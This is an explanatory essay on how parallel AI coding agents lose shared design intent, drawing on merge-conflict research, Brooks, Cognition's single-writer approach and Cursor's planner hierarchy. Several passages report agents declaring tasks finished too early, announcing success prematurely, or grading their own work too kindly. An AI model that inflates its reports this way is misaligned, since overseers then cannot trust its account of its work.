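# Keeping design intent coherent when many AI agents build one product in parallel

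## What design intent is and how parallel work divides it

The design intent of a product is its purpose, together with the decisions about how to build it and the reasons for those decisions. For example, an online shop's software exists to sell goods at the prices the shop has set, and its programmers may decide to keep recently read prices in fast memory because the main database is slow. The next person to change the software has to guess at whichever of the three they don't know. *Towards Decoding Design Intent* (2026), a study of ten creative practitioners, describes design intent as common across creative fields, often implicit, and vaguely defined. Implicit intent causes trouble when work is shared, because only the person who has it in their head can build well from it.

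The second builder is now often an agent, a language model that works in a loop, reading and editing files, running commands and reacting to the results. Many agents work side by side. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests, which are proposed changes waiting for someone to accept them. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent-written pull request in the same project. The overlap is concentrated in busy projects, since only 40.2% of the 2,807 projects had any. Each agent makes design decisions as it works, and where those decisions disagree the product drifts, meaning it gradually departs from the design intent.

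### What each agent can see

An agent works from its context window, which is all the text the model can draw on while it writes a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory. Windows have become large, and Anthropic lists one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for its model Claude Fable 5.2. When a conversation nears the limit, Claude condenses the older messages into a summary, which can keep a decision but leave out the reason for it.

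A larger context window still serves only one agent, though. What that agent works out reaches the others only through a message, a shared note or the code itself.

Agents working in parallel often see even each other's code changes late. A team keeps its program in a repository, which stores the files and the history of their changes. Agents editing one shared folder would overwrite each other's work, so each agent often gets a separate working copy. Git, the version-control program that most teams use, can attach several working folders to a single repository. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a system at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, in which several hundred agents ran at once. Agents called planners divided a goal into tasks and wrote no code. Other agents, called workers, each carried out one task on their own copy of the repository and exchanged no messages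 with each other. At the end, a worker sent its planner a hand-off containing the finished work and notes on its concerns and any departure from the task. A separate copy protects an agent from other agents' half-finished edits, but it also means that the agent sees the product as it was when the copy was made, unless it fetches later changes.

Merging brings the copies back together. *Merge-Bench* (2026) uses the usual terms for this, in which two versions, *left* and *right*, descend from a common *base*. If left and right changed different parts of the base, the version-control program combines the edits automatically. If they changed the same part in different ways, there is a textual conflict, and the program stops and shows the user both texts. The program compares only the text and does not consider what the code does when it runs.

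The parts of a program rely on each other to behave in specified ways. A module is a part that can change without requiring changes to the rest, as long as its interface stays the same. The interface is the set of names, inputs, outputs and specified behaviour through which other parts use the module. An invariant is a rule that must stay true everywhere in the product. Invariants are harder to protect than interfaces because there may be no single file that lists them.

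### A price that is out of date

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, use a small example to introduce STALE, their benchmark of failures that appear only when parallel edits combine. A shop's program reads and writes prices straight in a database, and two agents start from the same version of it. Agent A's task is to make reading faster. It adds a cache, a store of prices already looked up, and makes the existing update function clear the old entry:

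```python
price_cache = {}

def read_price(item):
    if item not in price_cache:
        price_cache[item] = database[item]
    return price_cache[item]

def set_price(item, amount):
    database[item] = amount
    price_cache.pop(item, None)    # clear the old price
```

Agent B's task is to let the shop change many prices at once. B's copy has no cache, so there a price change means writing to the database and nothing more:

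```python
def set_many_prices(new_prices):
    database.update(new_prices)
```

Each edit is right on its own. A's tests pass, B's tests pass, and because B put its function in a part of the file that A left alone, the merge reports no conflict. Now the merged program runs, with a lamp in the database at 100:

```python
read_price("lamp")               # 100, which the cache now holds too
set_many_prices({"lamp": 80})    # changes the database only
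read_price("lamp")               # still 100, where 80 is right
```

Agent A had created the invariant that every price change clears the cache. Agent B broke this rule, which did not exist in its copy of the code. A comment in A's code or a page of documentation would not have helped, because both would have stayed in A's copy until the merge. It might have helped to send a message during the work, to start B's task after A's change had reached the shared repository, or to run a test on the merged code that reads a price, changes it in bulk and reads it again.

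This is a semantic conflict, in which two edits each work alone but are incompatible in meaning, even if their text combines cleanly. *RefFilter* (2025), a paper on detecting such conflicts automatically, notes that developers' intentions are hard to capture rigorously. Researchers therefore look for *interference*, which occurs when the merged program fails to preserve behaviour that one of the edits established, or behaviour of the base version that neither changed. The lamp edits interfere regardless of intent, because the three steps end in 80 in B's version and in 100 in the merged version. But interference is much narrower than lost design intent. If two agents built price screens that both worked but looked nothing alike, a search for interference would find nothing wrong.

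Some incompatibilities are caught before the program runs. If one agent adds a required input to a function while another writes a call in the old form, a compiler for many languages will reject the merged program. Xu and colleagues call this a build conflict, a category between textual and semantic conflicts. In Python, the error would normally appear only when the call ran. A clean merge can also lose work. In one run from *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build features for the same repository, one agent's rewrite of a class replaced the region where the other had added two functions. The merge reported no conflicts, but the program failed because it could not import one of the missing functions.

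### How intent gets lost

The lamp is a case of outdated information. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruder case from a study of three coding agents that can launch helper agents (Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code). Two helpers kept their test data under the same temporary path. One deleted and recreated the path, and the other continued with the wrong data.

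Agents also settle unstated details differently. In an example from the 2026 paper *The Specification Gap*, two agents write parts of one Python class, and one stores the students as a list while the other stores them as a dictionary, a structure that looks items up by key. Either structure would work if both agents used it. In one of the runs that Li and colleagues examined, an agent returned a file's permissions as a number while the agent writing the tests expected text such as "755". This and some other mismatches caused nine failures when the parts first ran together, and the main agent had to reconcile them. Only 5 of the 804 coordination problems that Li and colleagues labelled were missing agreements of this sort, while 213 involved agents writing over the same or related files. But one main agent oversaw the whole task in all those runs, which probably makes such gaps rarer than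 they would be among agents that share only the repository.

Duplicated work is a larger version of the same failure, in which two agents each answer the same whole question. An agent in *CooperBench* warned its partner that adding a certain section to both copies would cause a conflict. The partner added it anyway, and the merged program kept the partner's faulty version. Planners also duplicate work, and Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* calls it "split-brain design" when two planners, unaware of each other, build one concept in different ways. Cursor had a swarm of agents rebuild the database engine SQLite from its manual, and the result had 54 packages, three of them for the query language SQL. A redesigned swarm with the same model and task produced nine packages. The redesign changed many things at once, so the figures show how far duplication can go but don't identify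 which change stopped it.

Reasons are easier to lose than decisions, because the code keeps working without them. *Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis, 2026) describes how they end up scattered over meetings, chat logs and informal conversations. A later programmer or agent then has to reconstruct them. If the line in `set_price` that clears the cache has no comment beside it, an agent may well delete it as clutter. One established remedy is the architecture decision record, a short document that states a decision and its context, status and consequences. More text doesn't always help, though. Li and colleagues describe a helper that received an 80,000-character brief, repeated much of the investigation behind it, and never produced the file it was supposed to write.

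Agents can also agree with one another and still build the wrong thing. The Cursor system that ran on separate copies was building a web browser, and the agents' early instructions were to implement the web's technical specifications. Lin reports that this was vague enough for agents to go deep into obscure features that few pages use. The first simple version also had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser. Lin blames the instructions for both problems and argues that a large system amplifies any flaw in them. A planner that misreads the goal copies the misreading into every task below it, and workers that see only their tasks have nothing to check it against. Requirements can also be lost when an agent delegates work. In a run that Li and colleagues describe, the task required a package to export certain information, but the main agent left this out of the helper's instructions.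 The helper returned the relevant file unchanged, and the program still passed all its tests.

### How many pairs could disagree

With *n* agents at work, each has *n* − 1 others whose decisions might affect its own. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairwise dependencies is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2.

| Agents | Possible pairs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 16 | 120 |
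| 128 | 8,128 |

Going from 16 agents to 128 multiplies the agents by 8 and the pairs of agents by nearly 68. The number of pairs is an upper bound on how many depend on each other, and usually a loose one. For example, an agent correcting a spelling mistake on the help page and an agent speeding up the database don't need to coordinate. Xu and colleagues took one pair of simultaneously open pull requests from each of several hundred projects, both by the same make of agent, and replayed the merge. Textual conflicts appeared in 119 of the 601 pairs they could test, or 19.8%. Their method could not detect semantic conflicts, so the share of pairs that depended on each other may have been higher, but the results give no reason to think that every pair did. Whoever divides the work can also choose tasks that seldom depend on each other.

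The formula bounds the number of pairs of agents, not the number of possible failures. Two agents can depend on each other in several places. As Xia and colleagues note, three changes can also fail together even when any two of them work together. There are 341,376 possible groups of three among 128 agents.

### One goal divided, or several goals that meet

Agents working in parallel often serve different purposes. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two situations that look alike from inside the repository. In one, a single person states a goal and a planner divides it among agents. In the other, different people send agents into the same code with separate requests, and the agents may not know about one another.

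Their example is a line of code that sorts a list. One person wants upper and lower case treated alike, and another wants the option of descending order. A planner who sees both requests can have one line written that satisfies both. Two agents with one request each may both replace the line, and their changes conflict even though each agent followed its instructions correctly. Mediratta and colleagues count a joint success only when the combined code passes the tests for both requests. On tasks that required the two agents to share an interface, 53% of the failures were cases where the code merged cleanly but then broke because the halves disagreed on a name, a function's inputs or the shape of the data. The researchers designed those tasks to require agreement, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary projects. It does suggest that these mismatches, which were so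 rare under a single main agent, are a bigger danger without one.

The price example could arise either way. If one planner issued both tasks, it had a single goal to consult and could have noticed that the cache and the bulk update concern the same prices. If the engineers asked for the cache and the sales team asked for the bulk update, nobody was in a position to notice the overlap. In that case there may be no shared design intent to preserve, and someone has to form one. Mediratta and colleagues argue that routing every request through a central planner becomes impractical once thousands of people contribute, although their experiments use at most two agents.

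### Who or what should hold the intent

People who build and study these systems give six answers.

- One agent should make all the design decisions, because every action carries implicit choices that parallel agents would make differently, a view that the AI company Cognition puts forward in jxnl.co's *why cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025).
- A hierarchy of planners should hold the design, with each planner responsible for one slice of it and the workers free to concentrate on narrow tasks.
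- The division of work should follow the product's architecture, so that each agent keeps to its own module and meets the others only at the interfaces.
- Written specifications, meaning statements in prose or code of what the product must do, should carry the design together with tests, since any agent can read the one and run the other.
- The agents should organise themselves, through messages, shared notes and the traces they leave in the code, with nobody in charge.
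- People should hold the design, because the purpose of the product is theirs to decide.

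## The view that one agent should make all the design decisions

### Brooks's argument for one mind

The case for a single designer predates AI agents. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks drew on his experience managing the development of OS/360, IBM's operating system of the 1960s. He argued that the most important property of a system's design is conceptual integrity, meaning that the design reflects one consistent set of ideas. He would rather leave out a good feature than add one that doesn't fit those ideas.

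Brooks was thinking mainly of the user. Each feature lets a program do more but also gives the user more to learn, so he judged ease of use by how much a system does relative to its conceptual complexity. If a program follows one set of ideas throughout, someone who has learned to copy a file can guess how to copy a folder. If each feature follows its own designer's taste, the user has to learn each one separately, and so does any programmer who later changes it. Brooks concluded that a design must come from one mind, or from a very small number of minds that agree.

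A large group could in principle stick to one set of ideas, so conceptual integrity doesn't strictly require one mind. Brooks's own favourite example was Reims Cathedral, where eight generations of builders each gave up some of their own ideas to keep the design pure. But he also pointed out that most European cathedrals mix styles, because later builders usually preferred their own. One mind is therefore the more dependable way to get conceptual integrity.

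Brooks had tried the alternative himself on OS/360. The architecture manager wanted to write the specifications with ten good people in ten months, three months more than the schedule allowed. Another manager had 150 people who would otherwise sit idle, and promised to finish on time. Brooks gave the job to the 150, who finished three months late anyway and produced worse specifications. He estimated that the lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging. This is one manager's estimate from one project, though he was admitting his own mistake.

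### The surgical team and what it costs

If one person makes all the design decisions, the rest of the team needs other work. Brooks's solution was a "surgical team" of ten, proposed by Harlan Mills, a colleague at IBM. The surgeon is a chief programmer who specifies, designs, writes and tests the program. A copilot knows all the code and argues about the design, but the surgeon decides. The other eight are a tester, a toolmaker, an expert on the programming language, a clerk who keeps the records, an editor, an administrator and two secretaries. They relieve the surgeon of every job that doesn't require design decisions. If two programmers split the program between them instead, each would know only half of it and they would have to negotiate over the rest.

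For larger systems, Brooks divided the work differently, between architecture and implementation. For example, the architect of a clock decides on the face, hands and winding knob, which are all its owner needs to know about, and the implementers design the mechanism inside the case.

The cost is time. Brooks put the work on OS/360 at about 5,000 person-years. He then made generous assumptions about a surgical team: that its ten members were each seven times as productive as ordinary programmers, and that having fewer people to talk to made them seven times as productive again. The job would still take

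5,000 / (10 × 7 × 7) ≈ 10 years,

by which time nobody might want the product. His remedy was to use many surgical teams, so that 200 people would have only 20 surgeons to coordinate, with a system architect above them. That makes the coordination problem much smaller but doesn't remove it.

The surgical team was partly a way to make the most of rare talent, because the best programmers were many times as productive as the worst. That reason doesn't apply to agents, since a company that can run one copy of the best model can run fifty equally skilled copies. The argument about conceptual integrity still applies, because equally skilled agents can make different design decisions.

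### Yan's version for agents

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, made that argument in June 2025 in a post called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, gives Yan's first principle as sharing full agent traces, not just individual messages. A trace records an agent's work, including the files it read, the questions it asked and the answers it got. His second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions produce bad results.

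His example is a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between green pipes. In the version Yan gave jxnl.co, a main agent asks one helper for a background with green pipes and hitboxes (the areas the program checks for collisions) and another for the bird. The first builds something that looks like a Mario game, and the second draws a bird from a different game. Both followed their instructions, but the main agent has two parts that don't belong together.

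Yan first repairs the arrangement by giving both helpers the main agent's whole trace, so that both know the game is Flappy Bird. This prevents the crudest misunderstandings, but the helpers still work at the same time and can't see each other's choices. They can therefore differ in visual style, write the same code twice or expect different interfaces. For example, the size of the bird's hitbox determines how wide the gaps between the pipes have to be, so whoever builds the bird also partly decides the design of the pipes. Yan then runs the helpers one after the other and lets the second see everything the first did, so it can measure the gaps before it draws the bird. The two helpers now differ little from one agent that does both jobs in order, which is the design Yan recommends.

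Yan's argument depends mostly on the second principle. Yan claims that a main agent can't list every decision that matters before the work begins, because many of them only arise during the work. If it could, it could send the list to both helpers and let them work in parallel.

The interview gives the example of some code editors that used a strong model to describe a change in words and a smaller, faster model to make the change in the file. When the strong model left out a detail, the smaller one often got the edit wrong. Brooks, who had seen this problem with people, wanted a puzzled implementer to telephone the architect instead of guessing, but the small model couldn't ask the strong one.

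Yan made an exception for helpers that only read. Claude Code and the similar OpenCode used helpers to list files or search for code and report back, while the main agent did the editing. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* uses the same distinction to reconcile Yan's post with one Anthropic published at almost the same time about a successful multi-agent research system. Agents that mostly read are easier to run in parallel than agents that write. *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* offers a sharper test, which is whether the pieces of work involve decisions that depend on each other. This seems logical to me, because ten agents correcting the spelling on ten help pages are all writing, but their decisions hardly depend on each other.

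Yan's advice was about the models of 2025. He told jxnl.co that good collaboration requires understanding what the other party knows and doesn't know, and that language models were still poor at this. He expected them to get better at it as single agents became more intelligent. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train agents for teamwork and stop relying on elaborate prompts. If that happens, the case for one agent could weaken even if Yan's reasoning was sound.

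### One writer with advisers

Yan revised the advice in April 2026, in *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*. He says on Cognition's blog that a narrower class of multi-agent system now works, in which agents "contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that only one agent at a time changes the code.

ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a detailed summary of the post, describes pairing a coding agent with a reviewer as one of Cognition's most successful arrangements. Devin writes a pull request, and a separate agent called Devin Review checks it for bugs. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per pull request, and Cognition classes about 58% of them as severe. Devin then fixes the bugs, and the cycle often repeats.

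The reviewer starts without the writer's context, contrary to Yan's first principle. Cognition gives two reasons. First, a reviewer that hasn't seen the instructions has to work backwards from the code, so it may flag a mistake in the user's own request, such as an insecure way of storing data. Second, starting fresh avoids "context rot", in which models make worse decisions as their context grows. After hours of work, the writer's context is full of old commands and abandoned ideas, while the reviewer reads only the change and whatever code it needs to understand it. The findings then go back to Devin, which has the user's instructions and discards any findings that would contradict them or widen the task.

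This still follows Yan's second principle, because the reviewer changes nothing and the writer makes the decisions. The reviewer differs from Brooks's copilot, who was useful because he knew the whole design. Anthropic supports the separation for another reason, which is that its engineers found that agents grade their own work too kindly, and that it was much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of itself. Neither company's evidence is about conceptual integrity, though. The severe bugs Cognition lists are logic errors, missed edge cases and security holes. A reviewer without the original instructions isn't well placed to notice that a correct change departs from the design intent.

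Cognition had less success with what it calls a "smart friend", a stronger model that a cheaper one can consult when it gets stuck. The company paired its fast model SWE-1.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that SWE-1.5 was often poor at deciding when to ask for help and what to ask. Passing on the whole context with a broad question such as "what should I do?" helped. The stronger model also had to learn to tell SWE-1.5 to read a file that neither had opened, instead of theorising about it. The arrangement worked better between two strong models, which could each hand over the problems the other was better at. So a single writer with advisers still has to be good enough to keep the design coherent by itself, which limits how much money the arrangement can save.

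### A comparison on equal budgets

Cognition's evidence is its experience with its own product. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison that varied only the model and how the agents worked together, keeping the instructions, tools and computing budget the same. Their preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), reports the results for each benchmark.

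The experiments compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator divided the task and combined the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated with each other. A hybrid team had both an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents. There were 260 configurations, across up to nine models and six benchmarks. A team had the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each member had fewer.

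The table gives the single agent's average score and how far the best and worst kinds of team scored above or below it, in relative terms.

| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
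| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on the command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software issues | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average over all the teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but results varied by task. Financial analysis gained from using a team because the work divides well. One agent could read the regulatory news, another could read the company's filings and a third could assess the effects on its operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a diorite wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory (which every agent could already see) to another and the crafting to a third, and used much of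 its budget on messages.

The gain also shrank as the single agent improved. On Finance Agent, a centralised team raised Google's models from 28% to 74%, while OpenAI's models, which started at 46.5%, rose to 79%. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 260 configurations, in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 *P*,

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression reaches zero at *P* ≈ 0.17, or a score of about 45%. Above that, extra agents tend to do harm. As a rule of thumb it did well, predicting whether teams would help or hurt in 94% of the configurations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

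The statistical evidence is stronger for the downward slope than for the 45% threshold. The 0.040 estimate that determines the threshold has a confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be much lower or higher. The table also includes exceptions. Decentralised teams did better than the single agent on WorkBench, where it scored far above 45%, and centralised teams did worse than it on Terminal-Bench, where it scored well below 45%. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

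Only SWE-bench Verified comes close to testing work on one product, since its tasks involve resolving a reported issue in an existing open-source repository. Terminal-Bench covers system administration, security and model training, where an agent may write code but isn't adding to a shared product. The other four benchmarks involve no software development. Even on SWE-bench Verified, the evidence for a single agent is modest. Eight models each attempted 20 tasks under each way of working, for 160 attempts per way. The hybrid team succeeded on about two fewer attempts than the single agent. The independent teams succeeded on about twelve fewer, which is harder to dismiss and fits Yan's warning about agents that can't see each other's choices.

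A fix can also pass its tests but fit poorly with the rest of the program, and the benchmark's score wouldn't show this. The study therefore supports the claim that dividing closely connected work lowers performance, but it doesn't test Brooks's claim about conceptual integrity.

### The objection that one agent is slow

*Single vs Multi-Agent System* names the two usual complaints about a single agent, that it is slow because it works sequentially and that its context is limited. Kim and colleagues can't settle the first, because they compared success at an equal budget and gave teams no credit for finishing sooner. People often run many agents because they will pay for more computing to get the product sooner.

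Yan accepts that a single agent is slower but argues that it is more reliable. Finishing early is of little use if the parts don't fit together. Adding people didn't even save time on OS/360, which had 150 people working on it. *CooperBench* reports a similar problem with agents, and Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes its finding that one model does better than two agents sharing the work.

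A single writer can also go faster without sharing the writing. Helpers can read in parallel, and Yan points out that an AI reads code far faster than any person even though it edits serially. How much this saves depends on how the agent spends its time. If a fraction *w* goes on writing, and *n* helpers divide the rest perfectly between them, the work goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*n*).

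If writing takes 40% of the time, ten reading helpers would make the agent about 2.2 times as fast, and no number of helpers could make it more than 2.5 times as fast. A quicker model speeds up the writing too. Cognition's SWE-1.5 produced 950 tokens a second, but the company judged it not good enough to lead.

These replies work for a feature or a repair. They don't work for a product with hundreds of changes a week, and Cognition doesn't build its own software that way. Latent Space, a podcast that interviewed Yan in 2026, reports that Devin's share of the commits (saved changes) in Cognition's repositories rose from 16% to 80%. A single Devin instance is unlikely to have made them all one after another. In practice, "one writer" seems to mean one writer for each task, so changes from different tasks can still conflict. In the price example, the agent that added the cache and the agent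 that added the bulk update were each the sole writer of their task.

### The objection that its context is finite

A human surgeon can keep a program in mind for years. An agent's trace grows with every file it reads, and on a long task it eventually exceeds the context window. Quality may suffer well before that because of context rot. Cursor first assigned a single agent to build its browser, and that agent did not succeed.

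Yan's reply in 2025 was to add a compressor, a model that condenses earlier work into the details later steps will need. Cognition trained a specialised model for this, and Yan warned that it takes a lot of effort to get right. *The Case Against Multi-Agents* (2025), a thread on the social network Bluesky, objects that an agent with a separate compressor is already a multi-agent system. Although Yan could answer that the compressor never edits the code, its output determines which reasons from the earlier work are available to the agent that does.

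After enough compression, one agent on a long task looks a lot like a series of agents, each leaving notes for the next. But it still has an advantage over agents working in parallel. If one agent had added both the cache and the bulk update, it might have forgotten by the second task that every price change must clear the cache. It could still have found the cache in the code, whereas Agent B was working on a copy that didn't contain it.

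Planning reduces how much the agent has to remember. Devin reads the code and writes a plan before it starts. Yan describes this as a way to manage context, since an agent that has committed to a structure doesn't have to keep recovering one from summaries. Better models also help. A developer interviewed by Anthropic says that declining quality over long contexts was a leading failure before the current generation of models.

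For the largest jobs, though, Cognition no longer relies on one session. *Devin Can Now Manage a Team of Devins* explains that when one agent takes on too much, "context accumulates, focus degrades", and every subtask suffers. A main Devin therefore divides the work among other Devins, each on its own virtual machine, then resolves any conflicts and compiles the results. ZenML's summary gives examples of such jobs, including a feature that spans ten pull requests or a week's work. Cognition still rejects swarms of agents that negotiate freely with each other, and presents the manager as a way to take on larger jobs without fragmenting the decisions.

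But the managed Devins write code at the same time, each with a fresh context, and by Yan's second principle each makes design decisions as it works. Cognition lists as an open problem how one of them should report a discovery that ought to change the others' work.

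## The view that a hierarchy of planners should hold the design

Cognition left open how one agent's discovery should reach the others. In a hierarchy of planners, a worker reports its discovery to the planner that set its task, and that planner uses the report when it sets further tasks and when it reports to the planner above. The root planner is responsible for the whole goal and each planner below it for a part, while the workers need to understand only their own tasks.

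The main argument for a hierarchy is that it separates the context needed for planning from the context needed for coding. A lone agent has to keep the overall goal and the code it is editing in one context window throughout the job, and The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives this as a reason why agents drift on long jobs. In a hierarchy, planners write no code, so error messages don't fill their context, and workers can do their tasks without knowing the project's history. Cursor thinks this division helps its swarms more than the speed of parallel work does.

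A hierarchy also needs few lines of communication. If every agent except the root reports to exactly one planner, *n* agents have *n* − 1 links, so 128 agents have 127 links, compared with 8,128 possible pairs. But the tasks can still depend on each other in as many ways as before. When two workers under different planners work with the same prices, anything one needs to tell the other has to go up to a planner above them both and back down, and every planner on the way has to recognise that it matters.

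### One agent, then twenty equals

Cursor tried other designs before settling on its hierarchy. The product was FastRender, a web browser written in Rust, which Cursor engineer Wilson Lin began as a side project in November 2025. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, the blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes Lin as saying that Cursor never meant people to use the browser. The aim was to improve the harness, the program that starts the agents, instructs them and passes their messages. Lin told Willison that a browser suited this purpose because it is complex and well specified, and because anyone can see whether a page looks right.

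At first a single agent held the intent in a plan it had written itself. Lin asked the model Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan and then kept telling it to "keep going". It wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the plan, got stuck on difficult details and often stopped to announce success. Lin then had the agent work out the dependencies between parts of the job, and manually started more agents to work on the parts in parallel. They produced more code but not much better results, since none of them could comment on the project as a whole. Newer models from OpenAI followed instructions more exactly and let the harness build a simple browser without JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. But Cursor expected a single agent to take far too long to build a complete browser.

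Cursor then tried agents of equal rank. Each one read a shared file to see what the others were doing, chose a task and recorded its choice. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task. The agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of between one and three, with most of their time spent waiting. (Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, an earlier account, put it at two or three.)

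Cursor replaced the lock with a rule that rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent read it. This cut the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The file recorded who was doing what, but no agent took responsibility for the design or for the project as a whole.

The locks were only one mechanism, and a better one might have avoided their problems. The agents' caution is stronger evidence for a hierarchy because it persisted after the lock was gone. But Lin gives no measurements of that caution, and one company's experience with the models of late 2025 isn't enough to show whether other self-organising systems, such as Agensh, need a hierarchy.

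### Three ways to put someone in charge

In the next design, a planner wrote down the approach and what the agents should deliver, then passed the plan to an executor. The plan recorded the intent, and the executor, as the sole lead agent, was responsible for seeing that the plan was carried out in full. The executor gave tasks to workers, and when it finished, a separate judge decided whether the job was done or needed another round. This solved many of the coordination problems because the workers could concentrate on their tasks while another agent oversaw the whole job.

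It was also rigid. Each round lasted as long as its slowest worker. A plan made in advance couldn't take account of what the workers discovered, so some agents went in unhelpful directions until the next round began.

Cursor therefore dropped the separate planner and let the executor plan continuously. One agent's context now held the design intent, and that agent could revise the plan at any time without waiting for every worker. To stop the executor drifting, Cursor had it rewrite its notes often instead of adding to them, summarise its context when it reached the limit, and read regular reminders of the goal. Cursor also removed the judge because it had found that agents were reasonably good at following instructions to the end.

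The continuous executor soon began going to sleep at random, stopped launching workers, did their work itself, merged changes badly and declared the job finished too early. Lin's explanation is that it had too many roles, since it had to plan, research, assign tasks, check on workers, review code, edit, merge and decide when to stop. Cursor hadn't tested this by removing the roles one at a time, but the explanation fits the argument about context.

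In the final design, the planner no longer wrote code, and planning became recursive. The root planner understands the current state of the project and issues specific tasks, without knowing which worker will pick them up. When its area is too large, it creates subplanners, each of which fully owns a slice and can divide it again. Workers do the tasks and know nothing about the wider system. The intent is therefore spread across the tree, with the whole goal at the top and more detail further down.

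In a demonstration Lin gave Willison, one hierarchy was working on CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, with nine planners and 111 tasks in progress. One planner's slice was the rules for custom properties, and another's was the ordering of CSS's layers. A worker was correcting how a single component handled namespaces. Most commits merged without conflicts, which Lin put down to planners dividing the work so that it seldom overlapped.

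### How findings reach the planners

A planner receives the notes in a worker's hand-off as a new message. It then fetches the latest code and decides what to do next, even if it had considered its area finished. Subplanners report in the same way, so information moves towards agents with a wider view without all the agents having to meet.

Suppose Agent A, which added the price cache, writes in its hand-off that every price change must now clear the cache. If its planner hasn't yet given Agent B the task of changing many prices at once, it can include the rule in B's instructions. If B has already started, the planner can only read both hand-offs and assign a repair. If B belongs to another subplanner, the rule has to reach a planner above both subplanners, and that planner may be reading a summary that mentions the faster price lookup but not the rule.

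The worker also has to realise that the rule is worth reporting. This is hard for an agent that knows nothing of the wider system, and hardest with invariants, because they affect code that the worker has never opened. Cursor's accounts include no measurement of how many important findings the hand-offs carried or lost.

### Why Cursor removed the integrator and accepted errors

Cursor originally added an integrator, an agent that handled merging. It was also the only role responsible for checking the quality of every change with the whole product in mind. But hundreds of workers had to go through it, and it became a bottleneck. Changing its instructions didn't help enough, so Cursor removed it and left the workers to resolve their own conflicts.

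Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be correct. Under that rule, a single typo or changed interface could halt the whole system. Workers left their own tasks to repair it, and many got in each other's way. When Cursor allowed small errors, another agent usually fixed them within a few commits. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and constant.

A constant error rate doesn't mean that the program usually works, however. The average number of errors present at any moment is

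errors introduced per hour × hours each one lasts.

As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 commits an hour introduce 20 errors and each lasts 15 minutes, the code contains five errors on average. That number doesn't grow, but the program may almost never compile, because one error can stop a Rust build. Lin accepts that the shared code may rarely be completely clean and proposes a separate "green" branch, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the code and repairs it before release.

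That remedy suits errors that a compiler or a test can find. Both halves of a split-brain design may compile, leaving no error to show that someone must choose between them. Cursor treated overlapping edits similarly, accepting some conflicts and expecting the agents to resolve them. This kept the agents working, but the outside assessments of the code suggest that it did less to keep the design coherent.

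The system ran for a week without human intervention. Lin reports about 10 million tool calls, the individual actions by which agents read files, edit them or run commands, and a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour. That peak is far above the average, since the project had nearly 30,000 commits when Willison interviewed Lin, which would be fewer than 180 an hour over a week.

About 2,000 agents ran at the busiest point, roughly 300 to a machine. To reach that number, Cursor split the browser into several streams of work, each with its own instructions, machine and hierarchy. People therefore did a further level of planning above the root planners.

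### What the hierarchy could not repair

The hierarchy could pass on only the intent it received. Lin may be right to blame the initial specification for the first browser's dead-end architecture, but the evidence doesn't show whether the fault lay in the specification or in planners that failed to question it. Lin thinks models follow their instructions "even if they're bad". If so, additional planners won't object to the plan either. It's also unclear whether planners produced that architecture, since Cursor had already built a simple browser without JavaScript before it introduced them.

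Other gaps in the instructions had similar results. Cursor had assumed that the browser would run at a reasonable speed, but the agents balanced speed against other goals only after Cursor gave explicit instructions and enforced time limits. Cursor had also asked for a browser built from scratch without specifying which existing libraries the agents could use. They brought in Taffy, a library that handles part of page layout. One agent added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, as a temporary substitute rather than wait for the project's own engine, which other agents were still writing.

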